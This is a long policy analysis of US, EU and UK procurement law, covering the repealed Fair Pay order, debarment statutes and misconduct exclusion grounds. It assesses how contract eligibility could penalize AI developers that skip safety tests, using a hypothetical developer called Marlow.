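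On free speech, Crone held that the rule would force companies to "publicly condemn" themselves over accusations they might be fighting. She took the phrase from a D.C. Circuit case about a rule that made companies disclose their use of minerals from war zones. She reasoned that thousands of agency findings each year were only the opinions of officials, and that many later proved wrong. The government argued that companies could post an explanation beside each finding, but the D.C. Circuit had already rejected that argument in the minerals case.

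The government's own figures partly undercut her argument. In fiscal 2015, the NLRB succeeded in 88 percent of cases before its administrative judges and the board, and appeals courts enforced 80 percent of the board's decisions at least in part. An NLRB complaint was decent evidence of a violation. But a public list would also have marked companies that later won their cases as violators, and contracting officers could have used the list without its being published. An AI rule should keep developers' reports confidential and require them to report facts, such as which tests they did not run, rather than state that they broke the law.

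Crone's third ground was due process. She cited *Old Dominion Dairy*, the case about contractors rejected for lack of integrity, and held that the rule would make companies defend themselves against accusations without a hearing. Her example was Gate Guard Services, a Texas company that the Labor Department had accused of underpaying workers. A court later found that the department had shredded investigation notes and inflated its damages claim by about $4 million, and ordered the department to pay the company's legal fees. Under the new rule, Gate Guard would have had to report the accusation years before the company was cleared.

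Crone went too far. Contracting officers have always been able to consider unproved allegations, and in *FCi Federal* GAO faulted an officer for not considering them properly. The Obama rule also gave companies an explicit chance to respond, which is most of what *Old Dominion* requires. Her objection is stronger where an agency's accusation was the only evidence. The AI clause outlined earlier would mostly avoid that problem because it relies on the developer's own records.

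Crone also found the rule arbitrary. The agencies had imposed large costs with no measured benefit, and she doubted that advisors could analyze complicated labor disputes in three days. The concern about expertise was justified, since the government's lawyer admitted that the advisors did not have to be lawyers, and Congress had refused to fund a Labor Department office that was supposed to train them. The plaintiffs also cited a survey in which more than half of the respondents from Associated Builders and Contractors said the rule would make them stop seeking federal work. That is weak evidence, because companies that oppose a rule have an incentive to say this.

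Finally, Crone held that the arbitration clause conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. Only Congress could make an exception. An AI rule could leave out such a clause. Crone let the pay statement requirement stand because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to win on it or that it would cause them irreparable harm.

### The repeal

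No appeals court ruled on Crone's reasoning, because Congress acted first. On February 2, 2017, the House voted 236 to 187 to cancel the rule. JD Supra reported that the sponsor, Representative Virginia Foxx, called the order "an unnecessary layer of red tape". The Senate agreed on March 6 by 49 votes to 48, according to LegiScan's *US HJR37* (2017). In the debate that day, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said he was joining many colleagues to defend the order (Congressional Record, 2017).

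President Trump signed the resolution on March 27, which canceled the whole rule, including the pay statements that Crone had allowed. He also signed Executive Order 13782, which revoked Obama's order and told agencies to consider promptly rescinding any guidance based on it (White House). He had to do this separately because the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel agencies' rules but not presidential orders.

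A one-vote margin was enough because the act prevents a filibuster, while ordinary bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) explains that 30 senators can force a resolution out of committee, debate lasts at most 10 hours, and nobody can amend the resolution.

Congress can use these fast procedures for only a limited time. Members must introduce a resolution within 60 days, not counting long recesses, after Congress has received the rule and the agency has published it. The Senate can use its fast procedure for 60 of its working days from the same date. If Congress adjourns for the year before 60 working days have passed in either chamber, both periods start again in the next session. A new Congress and president can therefore cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration.

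In 2017 this second review period covered rules from about mid-June 2016 onward. Obama's officials took almost 25 months to turn the order into a rule and missed the cutoff by about ten weeks. Had they met it, the new administration could still have repealed the rule, but only through ordinary rulemaking, which would not have created a legal bar to a similar rule.

### Would an AI rule be "substantially the same"?

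After Congress disapproves a rule, an agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form, or issue a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorizes it. The Congressional Review Act does not define "substantially the same." Its sponsors suggested that the debate on a resolution could show agencies what Congress objected to.

The resolution does not settle the question either. It disapproved a rule "relating to the Federal Acquisition Regulation", a phrase that describes every FAR amendment. Nobody reads the resolution as forbidding them all, and agencies have amended the FAR many times since 2017. The AI disclosure clause outlined earlier therefore has to be compared with the contents of the 2016 rule, as in this table.

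| | 2016 labor rule | AI disclosure clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Violations of 14 labor laws, mostly unrelated to the contract | Missing tests or safeguards on models that the government buys |
| Who reports | Bidders above $500,000 and their larger subcontractors | Frontier developers, whatever the price |
| What triggers a report | A finding by an agency, arbitrator or court, even under appeal | Credible evidence, mainly in the developer's own records |
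| Who sees it | The public sees the basic facts | Inspectors general and named officials |
| Effect | The officer weighs it before every award | The agency investigates, and hiding a lapse can lead to debarment |

The clause is a different rule from the Fair Pay order. Opponents could say that both make contractors confess to misconduct so that officials can judge their integrity, but they could say the same of the 2008 rule on reporting fraud.

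The answer would be less certain if drafters copied the 2016 rule and replaced the labor laws with AI laws. Such a rule might require bidders to publish every state finding against them from the past three years, including those under appeal, and assign a new advisor to rate each one. The change of subject should still make it a new rule, but an agency's lawyers might worry that it wouldn't. Drafters have no reason to take that risk, since Crone found the copied features unlawful.

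Agencies had reissued two disapproved rules by early 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*. The Labor Department replaced a rule on drug testing people who claim unemployment benefits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced one on oil and mining companies' payments to governments. Each replacement covered the same subject as the original but changed the details. An AI rule would differ from the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces rule much more than either replacement differed from its original.

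A developer that disagreed might not be able to sue. The act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it, and most courts that have considered this provision read it broadly. It is still uncertain whether the provision prevents a court from comparing a new rule with a disapproved one.

The Congressional Review Act is a greater danger to an AI rule after the rule comes out. Congress has used it to overturn 43 rules, 23 of them in 2025 and 2026. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes some new uses, such as canceling federal land plans and permissions for California to set its own vehicle standards. Even a rule that a statute requires can be vulnerable. Congress disapproved a rule that implemented a methane charge it had created by statute in 2022.

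Policies made without formal rulemaking can still face a vote under the act, which covers many guidance documents. The Senate has allowed fast votes on actions that agencies never sent to Congress, once GAO concluded that they were rules. A White House memorandum telling agencies to demand AI safety reports could face a vote years later because the period for a fast vote had never begun. A term that one agency negotiates with one developer is much safer, since the act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties.

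### What survived

After the repeal, officers could still consider labor violations, a power GAO had recognized long before the order. But they lost the disclosures, the advisors and the guidance, which put them back in the position the Senate staff had described in 2013.

Congress restored part of the arbitration policy in 2022, when it passed a law that lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment go to court despite an earlier agreement to arbitrate. The law applies to employers generally, not just contractors, and a president cannot revoke it.

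Congress also asked GAO to study how the Defense Department used information about contractors' workplace safety. GAO reported in 2019 that contracting officers could look up violations on a public Labor Department website. But GAO could not establish how common violations were among contractors, because the inspection records had no standard company number to match with contract data. It recommended that the Labor Department look into collecting one, a more modest step than Obama's order. To use state findings about AI developers, agencies will need records that identify the legal entity and the model the same way federal contracts do.

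State and local governments kept their own rules. For example, North Carolina's transportation department had required companies to disclose repeated or willful safety violations before they could bid. States could likewise ask for AI safety test results when they buy models. *Gould* would constrain them less than it constrained Wisconsin, unless Congress has passed an AI law that overrides theirs.

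### How long an AI rule might last

Executive Order 11246, one of the 14 items on Obama's list, shows that a condition on contractors can last for decades and still depend on the president's support. The order, which President Johnson signed in 1965, prohibited contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take affirmative action. Presidents of both parties kept it for almost 60 years. The Labor Department had an office to enforce it, and large companies built their personnel systems around it. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his second day back in office.

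An AI disclosure rule would have fewer opponents than the labor rule did. The likely opponents are technology trade associations, cloud companies that resell models, and developers that fear giving the government a list of their failures. Watchdog groups such as Public Citizen and the Midas Project would probably support it. Developers might be divided, since a company that already runs all the tests it promised might welcome a rule that exposed a careless rival.

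In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. That should make it harder for politicians to vote openly against safety disclosure. But the poll did not ask about federal purchasing, and few voters would notice if agencies quietly stopped using a contract clause.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and would be unlikely to use the Congressional Review Act to cancel an AI safety rule issued that year. Getting a rule issued would be difficult, because the FAR Council answers to Trump, whose order on the FAR told it to remove nonessential provisions. Congress could require a rule by statute, but the bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

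Trump has also used contracts to change how companies behave. His order revoking Johnson's makes contractors certify that they run no diversity programs that violate discrimination law. They must also agree that their compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act. His "woke AI" order sets conditions for the models that agencies buy, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause goes further by restricting the limits a developer can set. These policies will make it harder for Republicans to argue that a safety condition is an improper use of purchasing power. But Hegseth's clause could conflict with an AI safety rule if a developer's framework required it to refuse a lawful military request.

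A future president who wanted an AI rule should start early. At the pace of Obama's officials, an order signed in early 2029 would produce a rule in 2031, well before the cutoff for the next administration to use the Congressional Review Act against it. An order signed after about the spring of 2030 would produce a rule so late that, if the president lost the 2032 election and the other party won Congress, the new majority could cancel it in its first weeks. The Act's ban on substantially similar rules would then apply to AI safety disclosure, leaving supporters worse off than if they had never issued the rule.

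## Writing debarment into an AI safety statute

A statute could bar AI developers from federal contracts for safety lapses more securely than an executive order could. A later president could not revoke it alone, and the fast procedure Congress used to cancel the Fair Pay rule in 2017 does not apply to statutes. Congress can also make exclusion a punishment, while the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids agencies from using it as one. A statute would also avoid the question of how much a president may demand of contractors without Congress, which has divided the courts since 2022.

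### What the Procurement Act lets a president do

Presidents usually cite the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act, as their authority for imposing conditions on contractors. The act lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry it out, and its stated purpose is an "economical and efficient" system of buying and supply. Courts disagree about whether that statement of purpose itself gives the president any power.

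The D.C. Circuit has long read the president's procurement authority broadly. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), it let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines, because the policy had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. The Supreme Court has never settled how far the president's authority extends, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, but it has held that Congress has plenary power over procurement.

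President Biden tested the act's limits in September 2021 by requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that healthy workers miss fewer days and so make contracts cheaper. In *Georgia v. President* (2022), several states and Associated Builders and Contractors persuaded the Eleventh Circuit that the order probably exceeded his authority. The court thought that the act allowed requirements suited to particular projects, and that a health rule for millions of workers needed clearer permission from Congress. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), holding that the act lets a president make the government's purchasing more efficient, but not the contractors' businesses.

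The courts split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors. *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024) involved a company that ran river trips on federal land and sold nothing to the government. The Tenth Circuit still refused to block the order, accepting that better pay could produce better work. That November, in *Nebraska v. Su*, the Ninth Circuit held that a president's order must carry out a specific operative provision of the act, and that none of those provisions allows a minimum wage. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that the government's reading would "wildly expand" presidential power under other statutes too, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule Nixed by Ninth Cir*.

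The Ninth Circuit also faulted the Labor Department for not considering alternatives to the $15 wage, according to *Ninth Circuit Panel Rejects EO 14026 Contractor Minimum Wage* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department had refused to discuss comments on the order's legality, which it called outside the scope of its rulemaking (Holland & Knight (2024)). An agency carrying out an AI order should answer comments that propose alternatives and comments that question the order's legality.

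The Supreme Court declined to hear *Bradford* in January 2025. Biden had already withdrawn the vaccine order, and Trump revoked the wage order that March, so the disagreement remains. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and could sue in the Ninth Circuit, which took the narrower view.

An order requiring developers to supply test results for the models that agencies buy would have a fair chance of being upheld in any of these courts, because the results describe the product. An order debarring every developer that broke its safety framework would be much riskier. If Marlow, the imaginary developer, skipped a test on a model no agency used, debarring the company would look like the vaccine mandate, an attempt to use contracts to change how a company runs its whole business.

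### Six existing models

Most of the details below come from the Congressional Research Service. The Drug-Free Workplace Act contains a waiver, although the service's survey shows none. The Iran Sanctions Act has required a certification from bidders since 2010.

| Statute | Trigger | Who decides | Length | Scope | Waiver | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Bacon Act | Failure to pay required wages on federal construction | Secretary of Labor | Three years | Whole government | None | The term ends |
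| Service Contract Act | Failure to pay required compensation on service contracts | Secretary of Labor | Three years | Whole government | Secretary of Labor, in "unusual circumstances" | The term ends |
| Clean Air Act, section 306 | Conviction for a criminal violation | Automatic on conviction; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers it | No fixed term | The facility where the violation occurred; the EPA may add others | President, in the country's paramount interest, with notice to Congress | The EPA certifies that the company has corrected the condition |
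| Clean Water Act, section 508 | Conviction for a criminal violation | Automatic on conviction; the EPA administers it | No fixed term | The facility where the violation occurred | President, on the same terms | The same certification |
| Drug-Free Workplace Act | Breach of the act's duties, or enough workplace drug convictions to show a lack of good-faith effort | Head of the contracting agency | Up to five years | Whole government | Agency head, for one contract, to prevent severe disruption | The term ends |
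| Iran Sanctions Act | False certification about sanctionable business with Iran | Head of the contracting agency, which may terminate the contract instead | At least two years | Whole government | President, case by case, if essential to national security | The term ends |

The Iran certification would be easy to adapt. Marlow would certify that it had run every test its framework required for the model on offer, and a false certification would lead to exclusion. To check it, the agency would only have to compare the certificate with Marlow's records. But this would do nothing about a developer that truthfully certified compliance with a weak framework, or one that sold to the government through a cloud company and never signed a certificate.

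Some less familiar statutes make an exclusion last until the contractor corrects its conduct. Under a 2006 law on specialty metals, the Defense Secretary can exclude a supplier that knowingly used prohibited foreign metal until it has effectively addressed the problem. Another law bars colleges from Defense Department contracts for as long as they keep military recruiters off campus. These bars give a contractor more reason to change quickly than a fixed three-year term does.

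### What would the "facility" be?

The Clean Air Act's bar on federal contracts is probably the best starting point for an AI law, because it applies to the source of the problem and ends when the company fixes it. It covers only work at the facility where the violation occurred, and only if the company owns, leases or supervises that facility.

A company convicted of making false statements or tampering with monitors must also correct any pollution violation associated with the offense. If Congress copied this provision, a developer that lied about a test it had not run would have to run the test as well as stop lying.

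Unlike a factory, which has a fixed location, a model can run in dozens of data centers at once. Barring the data center would be pointless because Marlow could move the model to another within hours, and the building had nothing to do with the missing test.

Barring the model makes more sense, as long as the law covers its successors. Drafters could borrow wording from the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would also cover altered copies, such as compressed versions or merged models, and by default any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

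This wording is too broad for a contract bar in one respect. Many companies train on the outputs of rival models, so Marlow's lapse could make an innocent competitor's product ineligible. A contract bar should cover only derived models made by Marlow or its affiliates.

It is also too narrow, because Marlow could train a new model from scratch under the same managers who had skipped the test. BP's case suggests an answer. When the EPA applied the Clean Water Act's bar, the Deepwater Horizon rig was at the bottom of the Gulf of Mexico, so a bar on the rig alone would have had no effect. The agency instead applied the bar to the Houston headquarters of the BP subsidiary that had pleaded guilty. BP challenged this in court but dropped the suit when it settled in 2014.

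For an AI model, the equivalent of a "facility" would be the part of the company that decides when to release it. At Marlow that is the whole company, while at Google it would be the AI laboratory and its release managers, not the people who sell office software. An AI statute could first bar the model and its successors, then let the regulator extend the bar to everything the company releases through the same process, much as the EPA can add facilities under the Clean Air Act.

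The regulator would also need evidence that the developer had corrected the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, which would report on them at least every six months. These reports could show whether Marlow had run the missing test, acted on the results and fixed its release process. The EPA has no statutory deadline for certifying a correction, but the Commerce Secretary would have 14 days to decide a developer's application to lift an emergency order. A contract bar should have a deadline too, though two weeks may be too short to check a new release process.

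### Choosing the trigger, the decision-maker and the term

Requiring a conviction, as the environmental laws do, would make debarment almost useless against AI developers. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty applies to willfully violating an emergency order, so Marlow could skip a test without committing that crime. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Such a law might lead to convictions after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not after a missed test that hurt nobody.

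A finding by an agency would be quicker but less trustworthy. In Anthropic's case, one Defense Department official accused the company, judged it and excluded it within a few days. The law would at least have to give the developer a hearing first.

A civil judgment is the best trigger for debarment. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a framework and comply with it. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports, could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If a court found that Marlow had broken this duty, the debarment would rest on facts an independent judge had already examined.

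But developers can also violate the bill by publishing a document late. The bar should apply only if the court finds that the developer failed to run a required test or apply a required safeguard, or knowingly misled the public about its safety work.

Settlements are a harder problem because every developer will settle if settling never triggers debarment, and none will if it always does. The law could let the regulator hold its own hearing after a settlement to decide whether the violation happened.

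The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who is the obvious person to set the bar's scope and certify corrections. This official would know more about AI than a debarring official does, but might be less independent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary otherwise friendly to the bill, objects that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the job. The objection would matter more if the Under Secretary could also exclude companies from contracts, so courts should be able to review those decisions.

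Ending the bar as soon as the developer corrects the problem would make it a weak deterrent. Marlow could release its model early, collect the extra revenue, run the missing test and be eligible again within a month. A fixed term would hurt more but would give Marlow no reason to fix anything before the term ended. The two work better together. An honest failure would bar the model until Marlow corrected it, and a failure that its managers hid would exclude the whole company for at least a year. The year would apply even if Marlow had completely reformed, which the FAR's present-responsibility test would not allow.

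National security waivers should be narrow. A President would probably be too busy to judge whether one Army office could do without Marlow's planning software. The Drug-Free Workplace Act has a better procedure, in which the agency head personally decides whether to grant a waiver for a single contract. An AI waiver should also expire after perhaps six months, so that the agency has to look for a replacement.

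Drafters would also have to account for a clause near the end of the FRONTIER Act that makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit the deployment of a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a limit unless it expressly referred to the emergency power. Excluding Marlow from contracts for lying would probably not conflict with this clause. But if an official justified the exclusion by writing that Marlow's untested model could cause a catastrophe at any moment, Marlow would have a good argument that the exclusion was unenforceable. An AI contract bar should therefore refer expressly to the emergency power and state that the bar operates separately from it.

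### The case against automatic bars

Congress asked for a study of whether labor law violations should lead to automatic debarment. Christopher Yukins, a procurement law scholar, and David Drabkin, who as a GSA official had defended the settlement with MCI, led the study. In *Assessing Contractor Labor Law Violations Responsibility and Debarment* (2024), they summarize it and argue that officials need discretion because a violation does not always mean that a company is a risky supplier.

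Four of the ten largest defense contractors had repeated or willful violations of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law. Contractors with such violations received a quarter of the money the Defense Department paid its top 100 contractors. Excluding them all would have been chaotic. The department's contracting office sponsored the study behind these figures and had an obvious interest in keeping its suppliers, but the overlap between violators and major suppliers is so large that this hardly matters. The problem could be worse in AI, where automatically debarring one developer might remove a quarter of the frontier suppliers.

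Yukins and Drabkin also warn that companies would cooperate less. If settling counted toward debarment, a company might fight an allegation it would otherwise have settled. An AI developer in this position would have a reason to withhold its test records, the evidence a regulator most needs.

Agencies also tend not to apply automatic bars in every case. The study found remarkably few debarments under the labor laws that already require them. The Labor Department is reluctant to force a company out of business when its workers are still owed wages, so it usually lets the company correct its violations. The Congressional Research Service adds that if Congress intended a bar as a punishment, imposing it might fall within the government's ordinary discretion over whether to prosecute, even if the statute says "shall".

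If a statute makes debarment automatic on conviction, prosecutors can avoid it by choosing a different charge or defendant. Convicting Pfizer of illegally marketing the painkiller Bextra would have excluded the company from Medicare and Medicaid. In 2009 prosecutors accepted a guilty plea from a subsidiary instead, and Pfizer kept selling to both programs. The case concerned health insurance, not procurement, but prosecutors would have the same incentive if the military were using a developer's model. They might charge a shell company or accept a plea to a minor reporting offense.

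Supporters of automatic bars can answer that large contractors so rarely face exclusion now because officials have discretion. That is a fair point, so an AI law should not leave the decision entirely to officials. It could presume exclusion after a qualifying judgment and require the Under Secretary to publish reasons for any decision not to exclude. A developer's importance to the government could justify a temporary waiver, but not dropping the case. Prosecutors could still avoid the triggering judgment, but they would have less reason to than under an automatic bar, because the judgment would not make exclusion certain.

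### AI bills that use contract eligibility

As of early December 2026, no prominent federal AI safety bill was known to penalize a safety lapse with a loss of contract eligibility. Their sponsors prefer fines and powers to stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take office in January.

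Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An older Senate bill would ban deploying advanced systems that have not gone through a federal evaluation program, with fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

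The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19. They promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their announcement did not mention contracts, but they were still writing the bill and asking for suggestions, so this may be the best opportunity to propose a contract bar.

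The measures that do restrict contracts mostly concern a product's ownership or origin. congress.wiki's *Contracting America First Act* (2026) describes a House bill on software that handles sensitive personal data. A Senate bill would stop contractors from using the Chinese model DeepSeek on federal work, according to ExecutiveGov. According to LegiList's *HB 1395* (2026), Florida's House considered limits on AI contracts with specified entities.

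An executive order issued by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in March 2026 came closer to a penalty for misconduct. It directed state agencies to develop certifications in which AI vendors attest to their safeguards against harms such as illegal content and bias (longform.social's *California to bar AI vendors that can’t prove bias safeguards* (2026)). It also asked for recommendations on changing the state's suspension and debarment rules. The law firm Pillsbury quotes the order as targeting companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties".

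| Measure | Exact restriction | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting America First Act, H.R. 7604 | No new, renewed or extended contracts for covered software; possible debarment for a false certification | Majority ownership by people who are not US citizens, or lying about it | Introduced February 20, 2026 |
| Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act | Contractors may not use DeepSeek to fulfill federal contracts | The model's origin | Introduced in 2025 |
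| Florida HB 1395 | No extension or renewal of contracts with specified entities, and conditions on new AI contracts | The vendor's identity, or unmet conditions | Failed March 13, 2026 |
| California executive order | Vendor certifications, and a review of the state's debarment rules | Inadequate safeguards, or a court finding on privacy or civil liberties | Signed March 2026, with 120 days for both tasks |

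Parts of H.R. 7604 would suit an AI safety law, although the bill does not deal with safety testing. It would require vendors to certify their ownership under penalty of perjury, and would require an agency that grants a national security waiver to justify it to Congress in writing within 30 days.

California's order uses the kind of trigger recommended above, a court's finding, but it concerns privacy and civil liberties instead of catastrophic risk. The state could extend this trigger to developers that violate SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would displace SB 53's main duties if it passed, but states could still set rules for the AI that their own governments buy. California could then exclude a developer from state contracts after a federal judgment, even if Congress had not made that judgment a bar to federal contracts.

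## Exclusion for misconduct in EU and UK procurement law

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom makes an AI safety lapse a bar to public contracts, but the EU and the UK let public buyers exclude a supplier for professional misconduct. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation has no ground by that name, so an American official would usually have to use its catch-all ground. The UK ground also covers serious breaches of voluntary standards. But exclusion in Europe usually affects fewer contracts than in the United States, because each national buyer in the EU decides for itself and the UK's central debarment list was still empty in August 2026.

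### The grounds in the EU directive

Directive 2014/24/EU is the EU's main law on public purchasing, and its *Article 57 Exclusion grounds* sets out mandatory and optional grounds for excluding a company. A buyer must exclude a company after a final conviction for corruption, fraud, money laundering, terrorism, human trafficking or taking part in a criminal organization. It must also exclude a company that a final ruling has found to owe taxes, until the company pays or agrees to pay. None of these mandatory grounds covers an AI developer's failure to run a safety test.

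The optional grounds are more useful, and a member state can require its buyers to apply them. An AI developer might meet any of these:

- **Grave professional misconduct** that makes the company's integrity questionable. The buyer can show this by "appropriate means" and does not need a court ruling.
- **Significant or persistent deficiencies** in meeting an important requirement of an earlier public contract. They must have led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction.
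- **Serious misrepresentation** about whether the company qualifies to bid. A related ground covers misleading information that could influence the award, even if the company was only negligent.

An exclusion on an optional ground can last no more than three years from "the relevant event". After a conviction the limit is five years, unless the court set a different period. Buyers must act proportionately. According to the directive's introduction, they should exclude a company for minor irregularities only in exceptional circumstances, although repeated ones can cast doubt on its reliability.

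The directive applies only above certain contract values, starting at €140,000 for most goods and services that central governments buy. If a developer offered a European ministry its model for a few cents, as Google did with the US government, the purchase might fall outside the directive.

### What counts as misconduct, and who judges it

The directive does not define grave professional misconduct, so its meaning comes from the EU's Court of Justice. *Forposta* (2012), decided under an earlier directive, was about a Polish law that required buyers to exclude any company that had lost a public contract through its own fault in the past three years, if the unperformed part was worth at least 5 percent of the contract. The Polish post office had applied the law to two parcel delivery companies.

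The court held that professional misconduct means any wrongful conduct that affects a company's professional credibility. To be grave, it must normally involve wrongful intent or fairly serious negligence. Performing a contract badly is not necessarily grave misconduct, since the company may simply be incompetent. The Polish law was invalid because it excluded companies automatically instead of having buyers assess each one's conduct. Under this standard, Marlow, the imaginary developer that hid its missing biological weapons test, could be excluded, but a developer that missed a test through a scheduling mistake and said so probably could not.

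The buyer makes this judgment, even if the company is disputing the facts in court. *Meca Srl v Comune di Napoli* (2019) concerned a school catering contract that the city of Naples had ended after an outbreak of food poisoning. The caterer sued, and under Italian law its lawsuit prevented the city from considering the termination when the caterer bid again. The European Court of Justice rejected this rule because it would let any company protect itself from exclusion by suing.

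A buyer also cannot simply adopt another buyer's conclusion. In *Delta* (2019), a Romanian municipality had ended a contract with a builder because it used a subcontractor without permission. The municipality reported this on an online procurement platform (McLean, 2019, *ECJ guidance on applying exclusions to potential problem bidders*). The national roads company then excluded the builder from a different tender. The European Court of Justice held that the second buyer had to assess for itself how serious the breach was. If a French ministry excluded Marlow, a German ministry would have to examine the evidence itself.

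### Self-cleaning

A company that meets one of these grounds can avoid exclusion by proving that it has become reliable, a process called self-cleaning. It must pay or promise to pay for any damage, explain what happened by actively cooperating with investigators, and make concrete changes to prevent a repeat. If the buyer finds these measures insufficient, it must give reasons.

This is similar to the American test of present responsibility. If nobody was hurt, Marlow would have no damage to pay for, but it would still need much the same evidence of reform as under that test.

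In *Vossloh Laeis* (2018), the Court of Justice held that a company must cooperate with the buyer as well as with investigators, as far as the buyer strictly needs this to judge the company's reliability. Germany's competition authority had fined a maker of railway equipment for joining a cartel, and the company refused to give the authority's decision to Munich's municipal utility, one of the cartel's victims. Under the ruling, the buyer can ask for the decision even though it might also help the buyer claim damages. An AI developer would be reluctant to hand over similar findings about a safety lapse if it also faced lawsuits over that lapse.

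The company must also get a fair chance to present its evidence. In *RTS infra* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that a buyer could not exclude bidders for failing to volunteer proof of self-cleaning if neither national law nor the tender documents clearly required it.

### Three tests under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for violations since August 2, 2026.

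The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write and follow a safety framework and to assess risks including biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The directive has a separate exclusion ground for breaches of environmental, social and labor law, but that ground does not cover the AI Act. A buyer would have to treat Marlow's missing test as grave professional misconduct. It would not have to wait for the Commission, but it would have to prove that the act required the test, that Marlow did not run it, and that Marlow was dishonest or seriously negligent. The first point would be hard to prove because the act requires state-of-the-art evaluations without naming a biological weapons test. The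 evidence would also be hard to get, because developers give their technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, and a city purchasing department has no right to see it.

A sensible buyer would therefore ask every bidder to confirm which tests it had run on the model it was offering. If Marlow gave a false answer, the buyer could exclude it on one of the grounds for misleading information, which are much easier to prove than a breach of the act. If the buyer made the test a contract requirement and later terminated the contract because Marlow had not run it, other buyers could consider excluding Marlow for past deficiencies.

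**A breach of the code.** *Forposta*'s definition of misconduct does not require a breach of law, so breaking a voluntary code could count. But a signatory that departs from the code may still comply with the AI Act in another way, and the buyer would have to show why the departure made the company untrustworthy. Evidence that Marlow falsely told the AI Office it was following the code would probably be enough, but an open disagreement about what the code required would not. This ground also has the familiar defect of putting companies that make promises at greater risk than companies that don't, such as Meta, which never signed the code.

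A fine under the AI Act would be the buyer's best evidence of grave professional misconduct. In *Generali-Providencia* (2014), the European Court of Justice accepted that breaking competition law could be such misconduct, especially if the company had been fined for it. A buyer could argue the same about breaking the AI Act. The buyer would still have to read the decision, because the Commission can fine a developer for negligence or for failing to answer a request for information, as well as for deliberately skipping a safety evaluation. *Meca* suggests that an appeal against the fine would not by itself prevent the buyer from judging the conduct.

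A fine would also give buyers more time to exclude Marlow. If nobody has penalized Marlow, the three-year limit probably runs from the release of the untested model, so Marlow might avoid exclusion by hiding the lack of testing for three years. In *Vossloh Laeis*, however, the court counted the three years from the date of the competition authority's decision. If the same rule applied to fines under the AI Act, a fine in 2028 would allow exclusion until 2031, even for a release in 2026.

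### The EU's own contracts

The European Commission's *Early-Detection and Exclusion System (EDES)* (2025) describes the separate system that the EU's institutions use for contracts and grants from the EU budget. Unlike a national buyer's decision, an exclusion in this system applies to all the institutions. The official in charge of the spending decides whether to exclude, but must first ask a central panel for a recommendation if there is no final judgment or administrative decision.

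The EESC's *Non-exclusion Document*, an EU advisory committee's form for bidders, defines grave professional misconduct in this system. It includes breaking applicable laws or the profession's ethical standards, as well as other wrongful conduct that affects the company's professional credibility and involves wrongful intent or gross negligence.

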